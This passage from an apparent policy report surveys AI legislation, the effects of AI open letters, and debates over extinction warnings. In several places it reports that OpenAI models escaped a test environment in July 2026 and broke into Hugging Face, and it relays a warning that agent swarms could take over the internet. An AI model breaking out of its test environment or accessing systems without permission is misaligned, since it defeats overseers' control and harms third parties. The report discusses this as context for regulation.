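The SAFE AI Act comes closest of the three to what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want. It would let a federal testing centre limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. But the signatories asked for an international effort, which one country can't provide alone. Most of the Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, a long time for people who fear progress will soon be too fast to follow.

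The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes further than the superintelligence statement because its ban would be permanent rather than conditional. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents arguably showed the second ability in July, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill may therefore cover systems that few of the statement's signatories had in mind.

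Other proposals address the concerns of workers, parents and neighbours of data centres. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a law that would require AI companies to hold public charters and give unions and public-interest representatives seats on their boards. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that this is a framework and not yet a bill. Senator Mark Warner wants a fund to retrain workers. Senator Schiff has written both kinds of legislation: the MONITOR Act and, with the Republican John Curtis, a bill to protect children from chatbots.

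### Which harms the laws cover

Enacted laws deal with a different mix of harms from the proposals:

| Measure | Status | Main harms covered | Whose demands it most resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; under revision | Mass casualties or damage from frontier models | Open letters |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December 2026 | Release of dangerous models | Open letters, Pro-Human AI Declaration |
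| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Runaway AI research, unintended harm to third parties | *Pacing the Frontier*, Pro-Human AI Declaration |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Loss of control | Superintelligence statement |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Law since May 2025 | Intimate deepfakes | Public worry about impersonation |
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024, amended in 2026 | Manipulation, surveillance, unfair decisions, risks from the largest models | Rights groups and, in part, open letters |
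| Frontier laws in four US states | Start dates vary | Catastrophic accidents and misuse | Open letters |
| California law on companion chatbots | Passed in 2025 | Self-harm, children's attachment to chatbots | Parents' groups |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Passed in 2024 | Discrimination by employers | Unions and rights groups |
| Political deepfake laws in three US states | Passed in 2023 | False information in elections | The public and AI researchers |

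The EU AI Act mostly regulates how people use AI. It bans practices such as social scoring and sets duties for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, lending, welfare and policing. These rules address many of the concerns British unions and campaigners raised in their 2023 letter to Rishi Sunak. A separate part requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, which is closer to the concerns in the scientists' letters. The 2026 amendments banned apps that create fake nude images of people. But they postponed the high-risk duties, the provisions closest to the campaigners' demands, to December 2027 and August 2028, so these will be among the last to take effect.

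The state frontier laws vary in strength. Tam writes in *United States* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal reporting and whistleblowers.

The biggest gap is on jobs, which are among the public's leading worries, yet nothing in the table would stop an employer from replacing its staff with AI. The draft that the FRONTIER Act developed from, the Great American AI Act, would at least have required companies to disclose mass layoffs linked to AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Legislators may be neglecting the problem or may not know what to do about it. Retraining was popular among the local officials, but 58% of them rejected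 a universal basic income.

### Why laws are an imperfect guide to priorities

Narrow bills pass more easily than broad ones. According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, the only AI bill this Congress had passed by late summer 2026 was the one on intimate deepfakes, although its annual defence act also contained rules on military AI. That doesn't show that members of Congress care most about deepfakes, since few politicians want to defend fake sexual images and a ban on sharing them needs no new regulator. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes a similar pattern in child safety, where many of the narrower bills had support from both parties while broader ones faced disputes over enforcement and state laws.

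Committees are another obstacle. Obernolte and Trahan split up their 269-page draft because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). None of the 11 bills in the title had reached the House floor by mid-September. Some senators want a single committee for AI, but committee heads rarely like giving up jurisdiction. Ted Cruz, who chairs one of the affected committees, said the idea "makes no sense", WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports.

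The original draft also drew wide opposition outside Congress, including from groups representing industry, civil society and labour (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). One reason was a clause overriding state laws on how companies develop AI. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's focus on loss of control but told CQ-Roll Call, in an article carried by ArcaMax, that state laws did far more for child safety and consumers. All three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would now leave stronger state laws in place.

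A bill's text may not match its sponsors' reasons for proposing it. Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

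### Competition with China

The Trump administration has treated the rivalry with China as at least as important as any of these harms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the administration as focused on winning the AI race, mainly by removing rules it considers burdensome. The public seems to have different priorities. In AP-NORC's September poll, far more adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control than to competing with China.

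Concern about China doesn't always favour the AI industry. Many in Congress want tighter controls on chip exports, and the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar companies from selling their best chips to Chinese buyers. Some people who warn about AI share this concern. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

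Lobbying can pull policy away from even this priority. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Judged by its export licences alone, the government would seem less concerned about China than it is.

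### Have policymakers adopted the experts' agenda?

Some critics say that policymakers have taken over the agenda of scientists who fear catastrophe. The clearest evidence for this is a bill on self-improving AI. Rep. George Whitesides' office says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the bill "responds directly" to *Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,300 signatories by then. The bill would require a federal centre to track how well AI systems do AI research and allow it to ask companies for internal figures. Cruz, a Republican, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, and four states already have frontier AI laws.

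The main evidence against the claim is that Congress has enacted none of this. The president dismisses the central fear, and the legislative framework his White House published in March focuses on other issues. According to AP's summary, the White House asks Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Most of these measures would suit parents, artists and people living near data centres better than the signatories of the extinction statement. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers against data centre costs. No frontier safety bill had advanced that far. However, the Senate bill also changes federal permitting, so some senators probably voted for it with little thought of AI.

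The timing also fits the claim poorly. The extinction statement came out in May 2023, but the major congressional proposals date from the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and while AI was becoming an election issue. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Scientists may have contributed ideas such as limits on self-improving AI, but Congress may have treated them as urgent because of the breach and the voters.

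Calling these proposals "the experts' agenda" is misleading, because they reflect the concerns of the people who sign open letters. The AI researchers in the UCL survey worried most about misuse and misinformation, so a legislature that took its priorities from them might well begin with deepfakes, as Congress and several states have done.

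## Do open letters bring attention, money or new rules?

Most people who sign an open letter want something to happen, so the obvious test is whether it did. This is how the demands of the five best-known AI letters stood in early December 2026:

| Letter | Demand | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4, by government order if necessary | No major company paused, and no government made them |
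| Extinction statement (2023) | Treat the risk as a global priority | Nothing definite to check |
| Red Lines call (2025) | International agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | A declaration by 22 countries that AI must stay under human control |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Ban until two conditions hold | A bill in Congress |
| Pacing the Frontier (2026) | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | A bill to track automated AI research, and a voluntary accord on other safeguards |

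By this test the letters have mostly failed, the pause letter most plainly. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blamed competition, arguing in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that any company that paused would lose ground to less scrupulous rivals, so nobody could get the industry to stop voluntarily. He suggested building a "pause button" for use if AI began to look much more dangerous. *Pacing the Frontier* later called for something very similar.

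The closest a leading developer has come to a pause was after an accident. According to an AFP report in The Standard, OpenAI "paused" its own testing while it improved security, after two of its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. This was more than the pause letter achieved, though much less than an industry-wide halt to training.

Signatories tend to defend the pause letter as a way to draw attention to AI's risks rather than to secure a pause. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, told Analytics India Magazine that it had put safety and risk "on the public agenda", and that it specified six months only to make the proposal concrete. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, thought it had become acceptable for politicians to discuss AI's harms. These views fit what the MIT students heard in spring 2023, when almost none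 of the signatories they spoke to had expected a pause.

Some observers called the letter a success even sooner. *AI open letter has already achieved its likely real aim* (2023), a commentary published a week after the letter's release, argued that its true purpose was to start a discussion. As evidence, it cited President Biden's meeting with his science advisers about AI and the Canadian privacy commissioner's investigation into OpenAI. But almost any famous letter would seem to achieve that aim. The investigation was also about privacy rather than runaway AI, and the president's meeting was probably arranged before the letter came out.

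### Did the letters draw attention?

A fair test would check whether coverage grew faster after a letter than before it. This is very difficult for the 2023 letters, because ChatGPT had come out four months before the first of them. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found an average of 132 news articles about AI a month in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month afterwards. The later period appears to be about as long, so it would include the pause letter, but the average can't show how much of the increase the letter caused.

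Counts of articles on existential risk in particular run into the same trouble. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a newspaper database on 8 June 2023 and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and existential risk. Interest had been growing since about 2017, and by the end of May 2023 the subject had become a major talking point. She did not compare the weeks before and after each letter, and even a careful comparison would have had to deal with several other events. *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* lists them:

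| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Pause letter |
| 29 March | Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Time magazine for shutting AI development down |
| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to warn about AI |
| 30 May | Extinction statement |

All of this happened within 11 weeks. Google searches for existential risk rose during the same period, whatever the cause, and then fell back towards their usual level.

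In Sweden, the letters do not seem to have set the agenda for newspaper opinion pages. Bruinsma and colleagues found that articles about AI became much more common from January 2023, but those about short-term risks increased most and those about long-term risks only modestly. If the letters had been driving the debate, the larger increase would more likely have been in articles about long-term risks. The numbers are small, though.

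Politicians have also talked more about AI, but much of the growth has been about work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) measured speeches in 33 parliaments and found that the share mentioning AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. Among those speeches, the share connected to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these shares suggests that speeches about AI and work grew from roughly 0.2% to 0.6% of all speeches, which would account for about three-fifths of the total increase. Of the five letters, only the pause letter and the Red Lines call give jobs much prominence. The study didn't examine whether the speeches were linked to any letter, and yearly figures would be too coarse to show it.

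### What happens when people see the news

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers know which coverage each person saw. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, ran several in April 2023. It recruited 350 US adults through the website Prolific and showed each group of 50 one of seven news items. Two were television interviews, with Stuart Russell on CNN and Gary Marcus on CNBC, in which the scientists argued for pausing AI. These come close to testing coverage of the pause letter.

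Participants answered the same questions immediately before and after. They named three events that might cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. A separate post by the Existential Risk Observatory reports 300 participants' answers about a pause.

| Measure | Change after seeing the item |
|---|---|
| Named AI as a possible cause of extinction, or ranked it higher | About 30% to 52% of each group |
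| Average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI | Up by about 4 to 11 percentage points |
| Average concern, from 0 to 10 | Up by 0.7 to 1.5 points |
| Said AI laboratories should pause for six months | From 24% to 39% |
| Said the government should impose a pause if they didn't | From 22% to 35% |

The two interviews about a pause had the greatest effect on support for one, and 54% of people who saw either interview then said they supported a pause. A few minutes of television can therefore change people's poll answers, at least immediately afterward.

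The first measure is the weakest evidence, because someone who has just watched a clip about dangerous AI will naturally think of AI when asked what might kill everyone, whether or not their beliefs have changed. The change in support for a pause is harder to explain this way. But the posts describe no control group that watched something unrelated, so some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. One reader also pointed out that people on Prolific are more liberal and better educated than the public, and that the Observatory had not weighted its results to correct for this.

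The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets were more persuasive, since Fox News did worse than The Economist, CNN and CNBC. But each group had only 50 people, so the gap between The Economist's 52% and CNN's 48% is two people. The items also differed in content. The Fox News video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, rather than a scientist explaining why experiments must stop.

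Nobody followed up with the participants weeks later, which the Observatory lists among the study's limitations, so we can't tell how long the effect lasted.

The Observatory's surveys also allow a rough before-and-after comparison for the spring of 2023. The share of participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any news item rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. (The post calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.) The pause letter appeared between the two surveys, but so did most of the publicity about ChatGPT, which is the explanation the Observatory prefers.

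Researchers saw more of this news than most people did, but their median estimate of the risk didn't change in the surveys by Grace and colleagues.

### Following the money

The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter seems to have brought in money faster than any other. It called for research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial. Elon Musk signed it, and within days he had given the institute $10 million for such research. The institute awarded its first grants, to 37 teams, that summer.

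The letter may not have prompted Musk's donation, because he was already worried about AI. In 2014 he wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to a newspaper report that Nerlich quotes. The month he donated, he also attended the institute's conference in Puerto Rico, where the letter circulated. The letter and the donation probably both came from the same small group of worried people.

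The same fear also drew much more money into building AI. In December 2015 Musk, Peter Thiel and others announced OpenAI, a $1 billion project they presented as a way to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. That was a hundred times Musk's gift for safety research. Hendrycks told Analytics India Magazine that OpenAI had begun as a safer alternative to Google but ended up racing. He said Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they thought it careless, had then done the same.

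Britain provides the best-known case of government money after the 2023 letters. Its Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, had £100 million to start with and later became the government's AI safety institute. It is tempting to credit the letters with this, but the dates don't allow it:

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces the taskforce in a review of defence and foreign policy |
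| 22 March | Pause letter |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 30 May | Extinction statement |
| 18 June | The government names the taskforce's chair and says it will lead safety research |

The taskforce therefore came before both letters, and its funding came before the extinction statement. The pause letter could in principle have influenced the April funding decision. But the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* is mostly about growth, British-controlled AI and better public services. In it, the government promises "safe and reliable" AI but does not mention extinction or slowing AI development.

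By June the emphasis had changed. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* puts safety research first and links it to Britain's planned autumn summit. The choice of Hogarth also suggested the change, because in April he had written a Financial Times essay about the race to build "God-like AI". The budget was still £100 million, so the letters may have helped to change what the money was for, although ministers had also been hearing from Hinton, the AI companies and their own advisers.

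The American government appears to have provided less money. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast from September 2026, gives a figure of $10 million for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. That would be about as much as Musk gave in 2015, without adjusting for inflation.

Philanthropists who fund AI safety were mostly convinced of the risks before 2023. Several of the biggest signed the extinction statement, so their later grants are poor evidence that it persuaded anyone.

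Money also went to people who work on the harms AI does now. *Attention on Existential Risk* lists grants from two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose staff are among the sharpest critics of the extinction warnings, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say how soon they would spend it.

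These grants show that money kept reaching such groups in the first few months after the letters, but not that the letters helped them. Foundations can take many months to decide, so Ford may have chosen its August grants before most people had heard of the extinction statement.

### The summer of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* is the most promising case for anyone who thinks letters work. Within nine weeks of its publication, the heads of rival companies had called for a slower pace and the president had signed a safety accord with them. But a great deal else happened that summer:

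| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders officials to design a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release |
| Week of 20 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 24 July | Technology companies publish a letter defending open-weight models |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 4 August | AI companies meet officials at the White House |
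| 26 August | METR, which evaluates AI systems, publishes its investigation of the break-in |
| 9 September | News outlets report Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman agrees |
| 14 September | Trump calls the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" |
| 29 September | Trump and six executives sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |

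The break-in came before the letter and could explain nearly everything that happened after the break-in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't sign the letter, but in a podcast released the same day he called the break-in the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", The Standard reports. He added that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". He presumably recorded the podcast before the letter came out, so he was already using the word "pace" by then.

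Downes (2026), in a commentary on Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, identifies the break-in as the incident that motivated it, although Amodei had signed the letter and his title echoes it. Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it said that its research on AI that improves itself, published in June, already pointed to the need for tools to slow development. So the letter recorded a view that Anthropic's leaders already held.

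Earlier in 2026, the government had also already temporarily blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, a much stronger measure than anything in the letter. The White House meeting on 4 August took place exactly a week after the letter, but one would expect a meeting at that point even without it. According to Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026), Trump's June order had given officials 60 days to design their system for examining models, and that period ended on 1 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes the meeting as an attempt to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models.

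*AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence because it believed it was the only responsible company. On ChinaTalk's podcast, the writer Jasmine Sun said that his post had reached people far outside the AI world, including the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers. She thought the main change was that anger about data centres had merged with fear of uncontrolled AI agents. According to the podcast's summary, the break-in got through to people where years of talk about extinction had not. Sun also placed the letter before the break-in, but the break-in was disclosed about a week before the letter. She writes about AI for a living and misremembered the order within two months, so we should be wary of anyone's recollection of what caused what.

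Opinion polls don't show a jump in concern after the letter. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in September as in February.

The text of the accord offers another way to trace influence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* adds that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended without signing. Each company that signed is supposed to:

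- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including any risk that they help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator
- put a committee of independent board members in charge of the process

The monitoring must also ensure that models don't hack into other systems unintentionally. This requirement seems to be a response to the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents that Anthropic disclosed. The use of outside evaluators resembles a proposal in Amodei's essay, which Altman had promised to copy, according to a reply quoted on Manton Reece's blog. The letter's two requests were an international effort and tools for pacing automated research, but neither appears in published accounts of the accord. At the signing, Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins",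 according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and anyone who expects a race to have one winner is unlikely to help limit its pace.

The accord says it might make sense to turn its commitments into law one day. Trump calls them "morally binding", but for now no one can enforce them.

The clearest effect of *Pacing the Frontier* is the bill by Representative Whitesides, whose office said the bill was a direct response to the letter. The letter also got OpenAI and Anthropic to publicly endorse the idea of pacing within hours. These are real achievements for a letter of a few sentences. We can only guess whether it also made Amodei's essay or the accord more likely, because we can't observe what would have happened after the break-in without the letter.

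### The rival letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from a different part of the industry, came out four days before *Pacing the Frontier*. It defends open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. It asks the US government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

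The letter's signatories are companies, not individuals. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 of them by 2 August, including Nvidia and Amazon. Anthropic was not among them. Three days after the letter, it published a response saying that it had never advocated banning open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

The letter came a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best American ones. Officials in Washington had begun to talk about restricting Chinese AI, though the letter doesn't mention China. Its timing had little to do with the Hugging Face break-in. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that Nvidia will sell more chips if open models spread around the world.

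The letter also argues on safety grounds that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. But it concedes that once a developer has released a model's weights, they are "beyond the original developer's control". This is a problem for anyone who wants to control the pace of AI development, because a government can tell a company to stop training but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

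OpenAI both signed the open-weights letter and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. The positions are compatible, since a company can oppose restrictions now and want the ability to slow down later. Google and Meta also signed the open-weights letter, while many of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A politician could have cited either letter that week as the view of the AI industry.

The open-weights letter is even harder to judge by its results, because its main request was that the government not restrict open models. If officials leave those models alone, the companies can claim success, even though the officials may never have intended to restrict them.

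### How a letter might work

Open letters can plausibly matter even if nobody can measure the effect of a particular one. The best documented way is by attracting journalists with famous signatories. For *Publishing strategies and professional demarcations*, Graminius (2024) interviewed people behind 12 open letters on climate change that academics in eight European countries had published between 2018 and 2022. One group, disappointed by the response to its earlier newspaper articles, decided that a newspaper would take its text "basically just because of the signatories". The group collected signatures from prominent scientists, and its letter ended up on the front page. Academics who aren't famous can gather a long list of colleagues' signatures instead.

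British coverage of AI has followed the same pattern. When 116 specialists called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2017, the press described them as Musk and 115 others. But Graminius mostly studied letters that were published, so her interviews are better evidence of how letters succeed than of how often they do. She did speak to someone behind a Swedish letter that newspapers rejected, and there must be many more like it.

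Letters can also create what game theorists call common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Suppose most employees of a company would support preparing for a slowdown, but each thinks the others would find the idea ridiculous. They will all keep quiet, and each will take the others' silence as confirmation. A public list with colleagues' names on it could embolden them to speak, whereas an anonymous survey might only inform the pollster. The extinction statement had a similar aim.

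How much this helps depends on why the companies are racing. Two companies might both prefer to go slowly if the other did too, and race only because neither trusts the other. A public show of agreement could then be enough to stop them. Game theorists call this an assurance game. But if each company would rather race even when its rival slows down, because the winner would gain so much, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing that the rival is also worried then changes nothing, and someone has to enforce an agreement. Hendrycks's account of 2023 sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. So does *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeals to a government instead of simply announcing that the signatories agree.

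A letter may also make it politically safer for officials to act. A minister who proposes a new safety body because of some worrying papers takes a risk, but a smaller one if she can point to hundreds of scientists who have just said the same thing in public. This might explain the British taskforce's change of emphasis in June 2023. Members of Congress have also cited experts' warnings when introducing bills. But this only helps officials who already want to act. Trump called the danger a hoax even though he could have pointed to more than a thousand signatures from the industry's own staff.

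Recruitment is the most speculative route. After signing the pause letter, Osborne helped found a group at Oxford that studies how to govern AI. But someone who signs such a letter may well have been heading in that direction already, and one case doesn't show a trend. A good test would be to ask new AI safety researchers what first drew them to the field and count how many mention a letter.

### What the letters cost

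Open letters collect signatures more easily when they say little. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the extinction statement was kept to 22 words because its signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to prevent it. Hendrycks said the organisers hadn't wanted to push a menu of 30 possible measures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), they only meant to "open up discussion". Critics thought the statement asked too little of the companies. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) called it a "threadbare sentence" that contained nothing that might limit what the industry's leaders did next.

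*Pacing the Frontier* was more specific, and its drafters chose their words carefully. Mowshowitz admired how it avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown". Such careful wording may win signatures but then be lost in news reports. Some readers missed the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down. The AFP report in The Standard said the signatories wanted the government to help slow down the release of the most advanced models, which the letter does not say. Mowshowitz complained that many of the letter's opponents also ignored the distinction.

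Controversy over an open letter can completely displace the issue it raises. In one of the climate letters that Graminius studied, the researchers signed with their academic titles. The interest in conflict that had got the letter published then led the newspaper to run a debate about whether researchers should do that, and the climate dropped out of the discussion.

Open letters also lose their effect with repetition. One of the climate scientists told Graminius, "we have done the wake-up call, what next?", and others already found that open letters no longer excited the press. This started early with AI. The extinction statement appeared only two months after the pause letter, and Goudarzi (2023) introduced it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as "yet another warning".

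The most damaging effect of open letters may be suspicion, because so many of the people warning about AI also sell it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. A warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which may appeal to investors. Altman has said that any agreement to slow down must not look like collusion, or like an attempt by the companies to write their own rules.

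Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a subtler version of the complaint, accepting that the executives are sincere. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but thinks Amodei can't see that his moral concerns and his financial interests conflict. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank regulators, and Karpf replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

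If suspicion is the problem, personal sacrifice should be more convincing than signatures. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable AI companies, while the Anthropic employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* risked far less. That may be partly why his resignation caught the attention of people who had never heard of the letter.

Suspicion of national self-interest could be still harder to overcome, and pacing would mean little without China. When Amodei took up the idea in September, Beijing dismissed his proposal as a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. Critics had some grounds for this, since Amodei wanted laboratories in democratic countries to coordinate first and China to join later.

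## Do warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Some critics argue that the open letters drew attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors. Days after the letter's release, they replied with the best-known version of this criticism in a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023).

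They call the letter's dangers hypothetical and blame the focus on them on longtermism, which they describe as a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. They name three existing harms: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to enrich a handful of firms; the spread of synthetic media, which reproduces oppression and pollutes the information people rely on; and the growing power of a few people, which worsens inequality. They also argue that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides who is responsible, because a chatbot can't be held to account for its mistakes but the company that built it can.

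Gebru and her co-authors wanted rules that would make companies label synthetic media, document their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and moderators traumatised by the material they filter. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

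The statement unfairly claims that the letter addresses none of the three harms. The letter warned about propaganda and asked for watermarks on AI-made content, a proposal that Gebru and her co-authors praise. The letter's text, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), also objects to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and her co-authors agree, and add that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money shouldn't make them either. Their criticism of the letter's emphasis is stronger, since most people who heard of the letter heard about runaway machines.

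The charge that warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns combines several claims. The warnings might make the public care less about present harms, push those harms out of the news, divert money and political effort from them, or help companies shape their own regulation. Different evidence bears on each claim.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim about the public. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite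 them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The extinction headlines had the expected effect on existential risks, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

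| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
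| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those has a p-value below 0.05. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in how significant people thought immediate harms would be. The critics would predict this drop, and its p-value was only just too high. But it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one random statement from each category.

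Participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if existential harm means human extinction, and participants may not have taken the scale very literally.

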